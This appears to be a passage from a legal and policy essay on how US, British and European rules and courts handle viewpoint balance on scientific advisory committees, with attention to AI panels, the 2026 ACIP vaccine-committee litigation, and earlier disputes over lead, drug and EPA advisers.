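GSA's earlier guidance, the 2011 *Federal Advisory Committee Membership Balance Plan*, covered much the same ground. Both versions listed "the need to obtain divergent points of view" as one factor to consider, but neither explained how an agency should find out what a candidate thinks.

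GSA recommended but did not require balance plans for committees that Congress had ordered, so NAIAC never needed one. Some committees that deal with AI among other subjects did need one. The Department of Transportation's *Notice To Establish the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)* (2022) published a balance plan alongside the charter. FreightWaves' *New DOT panel to focus on deploying automation in transportation* reported that the committee would have up to 25 members, serving for up to two years. According to the Department of Transportation's *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee*, the committee issued recommendations in December 2024 on the safe and responsible use of AI in transport.

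GSA's *Membership Balance Plan* for its own committee on open government, dated April 2024, provides for 10 to 20 members with expertise in subjects such as access to information, anti-corruption, digital governance and media freedom. Staff would judge candidates on their education, careers, subject knowledge, and current employers and memberships. GSA's lawyers would check for conflicts of interest and for balance before the administrator made the appointments.

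The "Point of View" section lists fields of expertise, types of employer and places, but no questions on which members should disagree. The passage on "other balance factors" repeats GSA's general guidance almost word for word. The government has since terminated the committee. In *Federal Advisory Committees a Public Interest Matter*, published by the watchdog POGO, a former member called its membership "culturally and intellectually diverse". That may well be true, but the plan provides no way to check whether members were intellectually diverse.

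Charters and statutes for AI committees also describe members by affiliation and expertise. Congress specified the kinds of organisation that NAIAC's members should come from, including federal laboratories and disability rights groups, and asked for geographic diversity. FDA's *Charter Digital Health Advisory Committee* calls for experts in fields such as machine learning, wearables and virtual reality. NIST doesn't ask for candidates' opinions of AI's risks in its call for nominations to NAIAC.

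So ending the plans was probably a smaller loss than it might appear, since a typical plan wouldn't have stopped an agency from appointing fifteen people who agreed about catastrophic risk. But agencies no longer have to write down a conclusion about which viewpoints a committee needs. A good plan would have given critics something to hold the agency to. The selection criteria in the new determination, which are published in the Federal Register, could do the same, but an agency could easily reduce them to a sentence about "diverse expertise".

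### What "fairly balanced" leaves open

FACA doesn't define "point of view", which could mean an economic interest, a professional or political outlook, or a belief about whether AI systems will resist being switched off. Agencies have mostly used the meanings they can identify from a CV. GSA's 2024 guidance uses "points of view", "areas of expertise" and "perspectives" interchangeably. The difference may not matter much for many committees, such as a panel on fishing quotas, where a member's job running a trawler tells you a fair amount about what he will want. But a job at an AI company tells you less about whether someone expects a catastrophe.

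The law also doesn't set proportions. GSA advised that "numerical parity of viewpoints is not required", but also that too many or too few people from one interest or area of expertise could leave a committee unbalanced. An agency therefore doesn't have to give half the seats to a view that a handful of experts hold. Doing so would be false balance, which means giving a view more weight than its evidence or expert support warrants. But GSA didn't say how many people would be too few, and it is unclear whether one dissenter out of fifteen would be enough.

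Congress can set the proportions of a panel's membership in law. The law that created NAIAC also set up a task force on a national AI research resource, with 12 technical experts as members, four each from a government committee, universities and private organisations. Balance by employer is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure a balance of opinions.

An agency also has to choose a standard for balance. It might try to mirror opinion among experts or among the people its policy affects, or it might want at least one good advocate for every serious position, regardless of how many people hold it. These standards would produce quite different panels. Even "expert opinion" is ambiguous. If an agency filled fifteen seats in line with Field's survey, about six members would think catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but eleven or twelve would think technical AI researchers should be concerned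 about them, because some experts think both. The same survey could therefore support complaints that a panel had too many members worried about catastrophic risks or too few.

The reference to a committee's functions narrows the choice of members a little, since a panel that assesses evidence needs different people from one that recommends policy. But many AI panels have mandates as wide as NAIAC's, so an agency can find a function to justify appointing almost anyone.

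### Getting advice without a balanced committee

The simplest way for an agency to get advice without meeting these requirements is to use its own staff. FACA doesn't cover a group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, so an official can fill an AI task force with colleagues who share one opinion. Adding a single outside member would normally bring the group under the Act. Hiring an outside researcher for a few weeks wouldn't preserve the exemption, because she would be neither full-time nor permanent.

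Officials can also consult outsiders individually, or as a group if they don't seek a collective answer. The regulation exempts workshops, roundtables and meetings with small groups of experts that don't involve "regular meetings and collective recommendations". An official could invite ten people from AI companies to a workshop, ask each for a view and hear ten very similar answers, and the agency would have no duty to invite a critic. The agency can also meet a trade association or advocacy group that wants to present its existing position.

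Many of these meetings are sensible. An official who wants to know how a particular test of an AI model works should be able to call the person who designed it. But when an official uses a series of private conversations in place of a committee, outsiders cannot see which opinions the official heard.

An expert panel can also fall outside FACA if an agency hires a consultancy to assemble and run it, though the agency must then give up control of the panel, at least formally. FACA applies to committees that the government establishes or "utilizes", and the regulation defines "utilizes" as exercising "actual management or control" over how the committee operates. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that FACA did not cover a panel that a contractor had convened to review the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene.

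Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee are also exempt from the balance rule. If the parent will adopt a subcommittee's advice without further discussion, the subcommittee has to follow the rules on public meetings, but those rules don't cover who its members are. Since December 2025, an agency that wants to put outsiders on a discretionary committee's subcommittee must first justify it to GSA as it would a new committee. Congress told NAIAC's subcommittee on law enforcement to advise the president on matters such as bias in facial recognition, so that subcommittee probably can't use the exemption.

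FACA doesn't apply to committees of the CIA or the Federal Reserve, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee that couldn't comply for reasons of national security. That matters for AI because some of the best evidence on dangerous capabilities may be classified. Congress can also exempt a committee it creates from all of FACA or only from the balance rule, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner note.

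The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, are covered by their own section of FACA. An agency that commissions a study from them may not manage or control the committee, and may use its advice only if the Academies certify that they have substantially followed the section's requirements. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they appoint or intend to appoint, and let the public comment. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary committees, whose agencies have no general duty under FACA to let the public comment on proposed members. The Academies must also make their best efforts to ensure fair balance, but this requirement is looser than the one for ordinary committees because the Academies themselves decide what counts as balanced. An official who doubts her own impartiality about AI might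 find this arrangement attractive.

### British and European rules

The British and European rules put less emphasis on members' opinions. In the UK government's code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which is guidance rather than statute, balance is mainly a matter of expertise. A committee should cover the disciplines its work requires, and may include lay members where they would help. A department could apply this to AI by appointing a computer scientist, a lawyer, a psychologist and an economist.

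Ministers make some of the appointments under a separate code for public appointments. The version issued in 2016 called for boards with "a balance of skills and backgrounds". An assessment panel interviews candidates and decides which meet the published criteria, and the minister chooses among those. Candidates must declare significant political activity, but it neither counts as merit nor disqualifies them. These rules make it harder for a minister to appoint an unqualified friend, but do little to stop the minister from choosing the one well-qualified candidate out of five who agrees with him about AI.

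The European Commission adopted binding rules for its own expert groups in 2016. They distinguish people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest, from people who represent an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations, national authorities and other public bodies can also be members. The Commission normally fills the seats that don't belong to public authorities through open calls for applications. It aims, as far as possible, for a high level of expertise and a balance of relevant know-how, areas of interest, countries, and men and women.

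These categories make an imbalance between interests easy to spot, such as a Commission panel on AI products with eleven companies and one consumer group. But they don't show differences of opinion among members who sit in a personal capacity. The Commission or a British department could appoint scientists from ten countries, half of them women, with every relevant speciality, and still have nobody who took catastrophic risk seriously. Under FACA, a critic could at least argue that the panel left out a point of view.

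## How courts have enforced the balance requirement

Critics who think an agency has stacked a panel can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside agency actions that are unlawful, arbitrary or badly explained. They rely on the APA because FACA doesn't explicitly give anyone the right to sue over an unbalanced committee. They then face three obstacles: standing, justiciability and deference.

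Standing is the legal right to sue, which requires a concrete injury of one's own, and it isn't obvious that a committee's make-up injures anybody. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the main ruling in the dispute over the vaccine committee ACIP, relies on a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that read the injury requirement generously. Under that decision, Congress wanted the people directly affected by a committee's work to have some representation on it, so an agency that ignores the balance rule injures them. A group representing job applicants could probably use that argument against a panel on hiring software. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has an even bigger stake, but courts are wary of injuries that everybody shares. A safety researcher who had applied for a seat and been rejected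 because of a rule against people like her would make a better plaintiff.

A claim is justiciable if a court can decide it. The APA bars courts from reviewing decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. These include decisions under statutes so vague that a judge would have no standard for telling lawful choices from unlawful ones, and "fairly balanced" might be that vague.

When judges agree to decide whether a panel is balanced, they defer to the agency's choice of members, because many memberships could be fair and Congress left that choice to the agency. A plaintiff therefore has to show more than that another panel would have been better.

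### Can a judge tell whether a panel is balanced?

*National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983) concerned a panel of business leaders that President Reagan had asked to find savings in federal programmes. Anti-hunger campaigners objected that nobody on it spoke for people who depended on food aid. As Smith (2008) recounts in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, the trial judge found that the president's order was meant to bring in private-sector expertise on managing large organisations, and concluded that the campaigners had identified no imbalance a court could act on. The D.C. Circuit agreed.

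The campaigners could bring their case to court, but they lost because of the panel's mandate. Whoever writes the mandate therefore has a lot of power. An official who asks an AI panel how to speed up adoption in government offices has already partly justified filling it with enthusiasts.

In 1989 three judges of the same court wrote separate opinions in Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods. Consumer advocates complained that a food safety committee had members with ties to the food industry but none from consumer groups. Judge Silberman thought the court should not decide the matter. He wrote that the relevant points of view on any issue are "virtually infinite", so choosing a fair balance among them is a political judgement that unelected judges shouldn't make. Judges Friedman and Edwards both thought a court could decide. Edwards sided with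 the advocates, but Friedman found the committee balanced enough for its technical work, so the advocates lost two to one.

Most appeals courts that have faced the question since then have agreed with Friedman and Edwards that judges can decide whether a committee is balanced. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1999, mainly because other courts had. The Tenth Circuit had a better reason in 2004. Its case involved the Bureau of Land Management's advisory councils, and the bureau's regulations specified who should sit on them, which gave the judges a standard for judging the membership.

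In 2008 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the balance requirement for six trade committees, which covered subjects from consumer goods to information technology. Public health groups had asked the US Trade Representative to put a public health member on each committee and had received no reply. The Trade Act required the government to make these committees representative of industry, labour, agricultural or service interests as far as "practicable". Smith, writing for the court, found no usable standard in that law or in FACA. He wrote that the judges had "no reasoned basis" for deciding whether adding one public health representative would produce the proper balance.

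That objection is serious, and it would apply equally to a judge asked whether one worried researcher out of fifteen is enough. But it is less persuasive when a group has no seats at all, because a judge may be able to see that zero is too few without knowing the right number. Smith also limited the ruling to these trade committees and left open whether the Ninth Circuit could enforce the balance rule elsewhere.

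In Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler (2020), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, disagreed with Smith's reasoning. The case concerned an Environmental Protection Agency directive that barred the agency's grant recipients from its advisory committees. According to ArentFox Schiff's *First Circuit Decision Signals Vulnerability of EPA Directive Limiting Scientist Membership*, the trial judge had dismissed the balance claim because FACA doesn't define "fairly balanced". The appeals judges revived it. EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Environmental Management* explains that they drew on a 2019 Supreme Court ruling on the census, which held that courts can review an agency's discretion if the law sets some bounds on it.

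The First Circuit accepted that an agency may balance a committee in many ways, but said the balance must be fair in light of the committee's functions. A court could then ask whether the agency had recognised that its policy would affect balance and had given a rational reason for it. This is more manageable than counting viewpoints, because a judge can ask why the agency excluded all grant-funded scientists without deciding how many the committee should have.

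In NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr, decided later in 2020, a civil rights organisation sued over a policing commission whose members all came from law enforcement. A trial judge in Washington ruled that the commission broke the balance rule. He reasoned that Congress had passed FACA to limit officials' discretion, so it probably hadn't meant to prevent courts from reviewing their decisions. He eventually let the commission publish its report, provided it included a notice of the violation.

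In the cases over the policing commission and the EPA's directive, an identifiable group was missing or excluded. That made the judges' task easier, because they could see the problem without anyone having to interview the members about their opinions.

### Walters's proposal

Daniel Walters offered a way round Silberman's objection in a 2012 note in the Michigan Law Review, *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*. He proposed that courts examine how the agency chose the members instead of the resulting mix. A judge could ask whether the agency had identified the viewpoints that mattered for the committee's task, looked for people who held them and explained its choices. Judges routinely ask agencies such questions when they review regulations, and they can answer them without deciding how many sceptics a committee needs.

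The approach is attractive for AI panels because judges can't assess how dangerous advanced AI is, but they can tell whether an official made any effort to find out what experts think. However, courts using it could miss bad panels. An agency with good lawyers could run an open search, write a thoughtful memo about the range of opinion, and still appoint fifteen people who agree with the minister or secretary. Courts could also reject an excellent panel because the official chose it carelessly.

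Government lawyers in the vaccine case also argued that FACA's test is whether the resulting committee is fair, and that a flawed process doesn't by itself make it unfair. They warned too that reviewing the process would mean searching vetting files, comparisons of candidates and internal messages. This second objection is weaker if the agency has written down its reasons in advance, since the judge could mostly read those instead.

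### Kennedy's new vaccine committee

The biggest test of the balance rule so far began on 9 June 2025, when Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. In the Wall Street Journal that day, he wrote that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that removing every member would restore public trust. He also pointed out that the Trump administration couldn't otherwise appoint a majority until 2028.

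The first replacements followed two days later, and others in September 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen of them were still serving when a judge ruled on their appointments. Kennedy had added two more members in late February, and four seats were empty. His department had also removed representatives of medical organisations from the committee's working groups, on the grounds that these were "special interest groups".

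The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical and public health groups were already suing Kennedy over an earlier change to COVID vaccine advice. In November 2025 they added the new committee to the case. They said the overhaul was a pretext for installing people who shared Kennedy's "anti-vaccine agenda". They didn't challenge the dismissals, and one of their lawyers acknowledged in court that the secretary has discretion to appoint and dismiss advisers.

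On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal trial court in Massachusetts ruled that the plaintiffs would probably win. His preliminary order protects them while the case continues.

Murphy quickly found that the medical groups had standing because they had a direct interest in how the government controls vaccine-preventable diseases, as their past role in the working groups showed. The First Circuit's ruling in Wheeler bound him on justiciability, so he went on to ask whether the committee was fairly balanced for its job.

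### What the judge found

Murphy began with the committee's function. Its charter, which Kennedy had signed, directs it to advise on the use of vaccines and requires members to have knowledge of immunization practice and public health, the clinical use of vaccines, vaccine research, or the assessment of vaccines' safety and efficacy. Murphy accepted that many of the new members were distinguished in their own fields. But ACIP "is not just a committee of doctors", he wrote, and expertise in another branch of medicine wasn't enough.

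He then went through the members' biographies one at a time, mostly in footnotes, and found nine of them wanting:

| Member | Background | Murphy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Blackburn | Pharmacist, director of medication access at AscensionRx | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
| Evelyn Griffin | Obstetrician-gynaecologist, Louisiana's surgeon general | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
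| Joseph Hibbeln | Psychiatrist and neuroscientist | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
| Kirk Milhoan | Paediatric cardiologist | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
| James Pagano | Emergency physician with over 40 years' experience | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
| Raymond Pollak | Transplant surgeon and immunobiologist | No evidence of vaccine expertise |
| Retsef Levi | Professor of operations management at MIT | Only two papers on vaccines, both posted within months of his appointment |
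| Robert Malone | Biochemist who worked on early mRNA technology | Relevant research was over thirty years old |
| Catherine Stein | Epidemiologist with 115 publications, specialising in tuberculosis and infectious disease | No evidence that her work related to vaccines |

Murphy concluded that at most six of the 15 sitting members had meaningful experience with vaccines. That count is generous because it includes the two February appointees. Kennedy had named them after the plaintiffs filed their motion, so Murphy assumed they were qualified. Of the 13 members he evaluated, at most four had meaningful experience.

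Some of these findings are more convincing than others. A judge can tell without medical training that running an emergency department is different from evaluating vaccines. But when Murphy decided that two papers were too few, or that research from the 1980s and 1990s was out of date, he was making the sort of judgement that courts usually leave to agencies. The finding about Stein seems the most doubtful, since an infectious disease epidemiologist has at least some of the skills a vaccine committee needs. The government had also offered little evidence beyond the biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that a fuller record might show that some members had more relevant experience.

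Murphy said much less about what the members believed. The plaintiffs had argued that a majority shared Kennedy's views on vaccines, but he didn't try to count opinions, which might have been difficult because the committee had split 8–3 over hepatitis B. He reasoned instead that people outside a field can't supply a fair balance of the views within it, so his finding on viewpoint rests on his finding about expertise. He also didn't decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, since the balance claim was strong enough without it.

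Murphy also treated the way Kennedy had recruited the members as strong evidence of a balance problem, even if the committee's membership balance plan and the regulations weren't strictly binding. Filling seats on ACIP had usually taken about two years. The plan called for an email appeal to about 30 medical and other partner organisations, as well as past members, academic centres and others. A steering committee then reviewed candidates' CVs, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. Kennedy announced his first appointments less than four months after taking office. His department published no notice inviting nominations and ignored the committee's standing online application process.

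That looks similar to Walters's approach, though Murphy used the process to support his conclusion about the resulting mix, not to replace it. He also held that the government had probably acted arbitrarily because it never explained why it had departed from its own charter, plan and procedures. An agency might avoid losing on that ground by giving a decent explanation. The balance finding would be harder to overcome, because explaining why a cardiologist was appointed would not make that person an expert on vaccines.

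Murphy also blocked the January 2026 childhood schedule, which had cut the number of routinely recommended vaccines from 17 to 11. Several laws on insurance and public health programmes refer to ACIP by name, and he read them as requiring the government to involve the committee before changing the schedule. The government had argued that courts couldn't review such changes. When Murphy asked at a hearing whether a judge could review a CDC decision to sponsor "measles lunches", where people would go to catch the disease, the government's lawyer said that this would also be up to the agency.

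### Blocking the appointments

Murphy found that the committee was probably unlawful. The plaintiffs wanted him to stop it from meeting, while the government said that if he found an imbalance, he should suspend only enough members to correct it. He rejected both proposals and suspended all 13 appointments and every vote the committee had taken. Choosing which members to remove would have meant designing a committee himself, and he thought the health department should have the first chance to assemble a lawful one.

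He recognized that this would keep the committee from meeting, asking, "How can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" The two members appointed in February kept their seats on the committee, which has room for 19.

The government appealed only the block on the appointments. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In their fuller *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, they concede that the balance rule binds the government and that courts can enforce it. They say a critic can challenge a written policy on who may serve, like the EPA's directive, or wait until an agency takes a final decision based on an unbalanced committee's advice and challenge that decision. But they argue that nobody can challenge the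 appointments themselves, because the APA covers things like rules, orders and licences, and choosing an adviser is none of these.

The plaintiffs replied that an agency could then use a series of appointments to do what it couldn't do through a written policy. Woodward and Zorn answered that people could still challenge any decision based on the committee's advice. That is a fair answer for vaccines, because the CDC formally adopts recommendations and legal consequences follow. It is much weaker for AI. A committee like NAIAC sends reports to the president and Congress, and an official may come to share its view of catastrophic risk without ever making a decision that anyone can identify and challenge. If the First Circuit accepts the government's argument, an agency could fill an AI panel with people who all agree and face no lawsuit for years, if ever.

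Woodward and Zorn also disputed the plaintiffs' standing. They argued that any costs to doctors came from the recommendations the CDC adopted, which Murphy had already suspended separately. The scientists in Wheeler had wanted to serve on the EPA's committees, whereas the medical groups said they weren't claiming a right to a seat in a working group. On this view, the groups' only remaining interest was in who sat on the committee.

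On Murphy's review of the members, the brief contends that Wheeler allows "record review, not résumé review", and that a court should step in only if an agency crosses an outer boundary, for example by excluding a whole category of people or choosing a roster that is plainly irreconcilable with the committee's charter. Murphy could reply that he had found such a roster, since the charter calls for knowledge of vaccines and nine of the 13 members he examined seemed not to have enough of it.

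The government has a stronger argument about the remedy. Its lawyers say that the plaintiffs cited no case in which a court had suspended an individual appointment to cure an imbalance. Murphy's order also removed four people he had never found unqualified, because he thought the selection process had tainted the whole committee. He also called it a "close call" whether the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, which this kind of early relief requires.

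At the hearing on 6 October 2026, some of the three appeals judges shared these doubts. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees, Raymond reported. "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address," he added. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge couldn't tell what authority the order rested on. Murphy did partly explain the harm in his order. He expected the committee to vote again within days, and reasoned that a ruling at the end of the case couldn't undo the damage done in the meantime. But he could perhaps have waited for those votes and suspended them, as he did with the earlier ones. The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

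### The cost of winning

In the meantime, the plaintiffs have got rid of a vaccine committee they considered unfit, and the country has no working one. The older childhood schedule remains in force, but nobody can issue new ACIP recommendations, including on flu shots. Woodward and Zorn note that vaccine coverage now depends partly on an insurers' association's voluntary pledge, which runs until 2027.

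The two sides dispute who is to blame for the gap. Murphy didn't forbid new appointments, and the plaintiffs say Kennedy could solve the problem by choosing credible, qualified people. The government says it fears the court would block them too. It has some reason for this fear, since one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told an interviewer that if Kennedy made more appointments, "you can rest assured that we will act". But the fear only partly explains why the seats have stayed empty, because Kennedy had more than six months between the order and the hearing to invite nominations publicly and appoint people with obvious vaccine experience. A legal challenge to such a group would have been much weaker.

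Courts have gentler remedies, such as the notice on the policing commission's report, which let readers judge the report for themselves. In a 2019 Montana case, a judge issued a use injunction, which barred an agency from using a committee's recommendations. Murphy saw no need for one because ACIP's votes had legal force that he could suspend directly. An AI panel's report would usually have no legal force, so a use injunction might be the strongest remedy available. It would also be hard to enforce, since an official who has read a persuasive report can't easily disregard it.

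Delay is another drawback to consider before suing over an AI panel. If a court suspended a panel because it had no experts on catastrophic risk, the government would get no advice from it on either catastrophic risk or discrimination until someone filled the seats again.

### When every member is qualified

Murphy could test expertise because the charter specified what members should know and their biographies gave at least a rough idea of whether they knew it. But suppose an agency appointed fifteen accomplished people to an AI panel, including machine learning researchers, security specialists and lawyers, and all of them thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The panel would pass Murphy's test because each member belongs to the relevant expert community, and he didn't explain in his order how a court should measure balance within such a community.

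A critic could cite surveys of experts, but Silberman's objection would apply to them too. Field's results showed that the same experts can look sceptical or worried depending on the question, so this panel could seem lopsided on one measure and balanced on another. Experts also disagree about timelines, the value of safety tests and whether to slow development, and a judge has no obvious way to decide which of these disagreements the panel has to reflect.

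A legal challenge would be easier to win if the missing view belonged to a visible group. A panel drawn entirely from AI companies would resemble the policing commission. A panel that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a safety organisation would also resemble it to some extent, especially if the agency had put that rule in writing.

A lawyer might also present a missing viewpoint as missing expertise. If the panel's charter tells it to advise on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, the critic could argue, as the plaintiffs did about vaccines, that the panel needs members who have studied the subject. Most of those members would probably be worried about it, since the safety researchers in Field's sample strongly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. But people who aren't worried about losing control of AI have less reason to spend their careers studying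 it, so a panel that relied only on specialists could give their concern more weight than it deserves. This is less of a problem in vaccine research, because people go into it for many reasons and the evidence is much better.

Whether a court can enforce balance therefore depends largely on what the agency has written down. The Tenth Circuit could review the land councils because regulations described their membership, and Murphy relied on ACIP's charter and balance plan. An AI panel's charter could name the disagreements its members should cover, which would give a court something definite to check. But an agency that wants more discretion has a reason to keep its charter vague, and since December 2025 it hasn't had to write a balance plan either.

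## Disputes over who sits on scientific committees

Governments changed the membership of scientific committees long before the vaccine case, and often no judge reviewed the changes. Officials usually gave a reason that sounded fair, and sometimes the old committee had arguably been one-sided too.

### The lead-poisoning committee, 2002

In 1991 the CDC set its threshold for childhood lead poisoning at 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Later studies linked even lower levels to developmental problems. By the summer of 2002, people familiar with the agency's advisory committee on lead expected it to favour a stricter threshold, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lead Poisoning Prevention Panel Influenced by Industry*. A few weeks before the committee was to discuss the change, the office of Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, rejected several candidates chosen by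 CDC scientists and named five of its own, one of whom later withdrew. A former chair of the committee said that no health secretary had overruled such nominations before.

Thompson's office also passed over Michael Weitzman, a researcher on lead poisoning who says CDC staff had planned to nominate him as chair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that the office "dismissed" him. But the minutes of that autumn's meeting, CDC's *Advisory Committee on Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention Meeting* (2002), record that his term had expired and that he would keep chairing a workgroup on the effects of low lead levels. The difference matters because a secretary can often remove a member without dismissing them, by waiting for their term to end.

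A spokesman for the department said that it didn't consider itself bound by an agency's nominations and took recommendations from people inside and outside the government. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the department preferred these five.

One of the five, Sergio Piomelli, made a better case at the October meeting, when he complained that two members of the low-level workgroup had published findings of harm at low levels that he said many experts had criticised. He wanted the group to include somebody who didn't assume in advance that low levels did major harm. A CDC official replied that the group was balanced and its members credible, and no other committee member shared Piomelli's concern. Piomelli had a point, since people who report a harm usually believe in it, but a workgroup without anyone who had found such harm would have excluded some of the people who knew the research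 best.

Critics objected that all five of Thompson's choices were likely to oppose a stricter threshold, and that at least two had financial ties to the lead industry. One of these, William Banner, had testified for a paint company that no study had adequately linked lead to cognitive problems below 70 micrograms, seven times the existing threshold. The government's routine vetting found no conflict of interest that would legally bar him. Choosing five people who would probably agree, just before the committee took up the question, is harder to defend than appointing a single dissenter.

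The threshold stayed at 10 for another decade, but it is unclear how much the appointments contributed to that. According to the minutes, few published studies at the time bore directly on levels below 10, and the CDC hadn't asked the workgroup or the committee to act on them. In January 2012 the committee, with different evidence before it, concluded that no level of lead is safe for children. The CDC accepted its advice that May and replaced the threshold with a reference value of 5.

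### David Nutt and the drugs council, 2009

The British dispute began when David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, said in a public lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. The council advises ministers on how to classify illegal drugs, and the government had already rejected its advice to keep cannabis in class C and to move ecstasy down from class A. On 30 October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked Nutt.

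*Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes Johnson's letter to Nutt, which said "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy". In a letter of protest published as *Scientific Advice and Government* (Jones, 2009), the MP Lynne Jones summarised the further reasons Johnson gave Parliament. He said that Nutt hadn't made clear he was speaking for himself, had published documents without showing the Home Office first, and shouldn't have criticised ministers and their policy. The think tank Civitas defended the sacking in *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009). It saw no suppression of free expression and no reason for other scientists to refuse to advise the government.

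Johnson's position had some merit, because ministers may find it hard to treat a committee's report on a policy as neutral if its chair has campaigned against that policy. But Jones cited the host of the lecture, who said that Nutt had never mentioned his role as chair. She also pointed out that the government had called the independence of its advisers "critical" only days before the sacking. The council told Johnson in a letter, reported by The Independent, that a majority of its members had "serious concerns".

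After the sacking, the government still didn't follow the council's advice on either drug. An MP asked Johnson whether it would have been irresponsible to put cannabis in a lower class if more young people had then used it, and Johnson agreed that it would. Jones replied with his own department's figures. Cannabis moved to class C in January 2004, and the share of 16- to 24-year-olds who reported using it in the past year fell from 25.3% in 2003/04 to 18% in 2007/08. The lower classification may not have caused the fall, but the figures hardly support Johnson's worry.

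Two members resigned within days of the sacking and three more on 10 November. Another two left the following spring, around the time the government banned the drug mephedrone. One of them said ministers had given in to media and political pressure. Johnson promised to write to the whole council with his reasons whenever he rejected its advice.

The dispute also led to the UK government's 2010 principles on scientific advice. A draft had called for ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position", an odd duty for an independent adviser. *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reported that the final version dropped this but kept a clause that eminent academics had protested against, under which neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. A minister could easily stretch that clause to cover awkward public criticism. Under the principles,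 advisers should also make clear in what capacity they are speaking, and ministers should not criticise or reject advice before it is published. The principles weren't legally binding. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that a minister who had lost trust in an adviser would in future consult him or the science minister before dismissing the adviser, as Lewcock reported in Chemistry World.

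The *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* then loosened the rules on who sits on the council. The Home Secretary no longer had to appoint at least one person with wide and recent experience in each of medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and chemistry, or to include members with experience of the social problems that drugs cause. The UK Government said it wanted to keep the council's expertise while giving its membership "flexibility to respond to the accelerating pace of challenges". The UK Drug Policy Commission, an independent body, had asked the government to reconsider.

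Flexibility can be useful, since a list of professions drawn up in 1971 may not suit the drugs of 2011. A list written today for an AI panel would probably become outdated much faster. But the law now allows a Home Secretary to appoint a drugs council with no chemists or pharmacists.

### The EPA's scientific advisers, 2017 to 2025

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Trump, barred anyone who held an EPA grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. His directive also called for more members from state, tribal and local governments, a wider range of states, and regular rotation of members.

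Pruitt presented the grant rule as a way to make advisers independent of the agency. Friedman (2019) reported in *EPA Broke Rules in Shake-Up of Science Panels, Federal Watchdog Says* that Pruitt thought the panels didn't fairly represent the country's regions or the industries that EPA rules affect. The agency later defended the results in its comments on GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), arguing that the Science Advisory Board, its largest committee, had become unbalanced because 77% of its members came from one "stakeholder group", academia.

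This is one of the more persuasive complaints that an earlier committee was one-sided. Professors may well underrate the practical cost of a regulation, and a scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money might hesitate to annoy the EPA. But professors disagree among themselves. Critics also objected that the rule was selective. At a congressional hearing covered by Government Executive (2019), Representative Mikie Sherrill complained that Pruitt had banned some researchers but still let people paid by industry serve.

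GAO compared the first 15 months or so of the Trump administration with the same period under President Obama:

| Committee and measure | January 2017 to March 2018 | January 2009 to March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board: academics' share of seats | 77% to 50% | 83% to 82% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: academics' share of seats | 65% to 20% | 55% to 56% |
| Science Advisory Board: members who left | 45% | 35% |
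| Board of Scientific Counselors: members who left | 71% | 18% |
| Clean Air Act Advisory Committee: members who left | 62% | 3% |
| Pesticide Program Dialogue Committee: members who left | 63% | 0% |

GAO found notable changes in only four of the 18 committees it examined, counting a change as notable if it differed by at least 20 percentage points from the change after January 2009. Some of the committees were very small. The Board of Scientific Counselors, which reviews EPA research, lost 12 of its 17 members, but the EPA noted that one had resigned and five had already served the maximum six years. The figures don't show how many people left because of the grant rule.

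GAO's finding about procedure is probably more useful to anyone choosing an AI panel. EPA staff are supposed to draw up a "draft membership grid", which names at least one candidate and one alternate for each point of view and explains why staff recommend them. In fiscal year 2018 the agency filled 20 seats on the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee without one. Managers asked for briefings instead and chose from the whole list of nominees. The EPA called this a "more robust" process within the administrator's discretion. GAO accepted that managers could hold briefings, but the agency never gave GAO the briefing documents, so outsiders couldn't tell why managers had chosen these 20 people.

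Ethics officials also failed to certify 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms that GAO checked. Pruitt was not solely to blame, because the Office of Government Ethics had found similar lapses in the EPA's paperwork from 2015, before he ran the agency.

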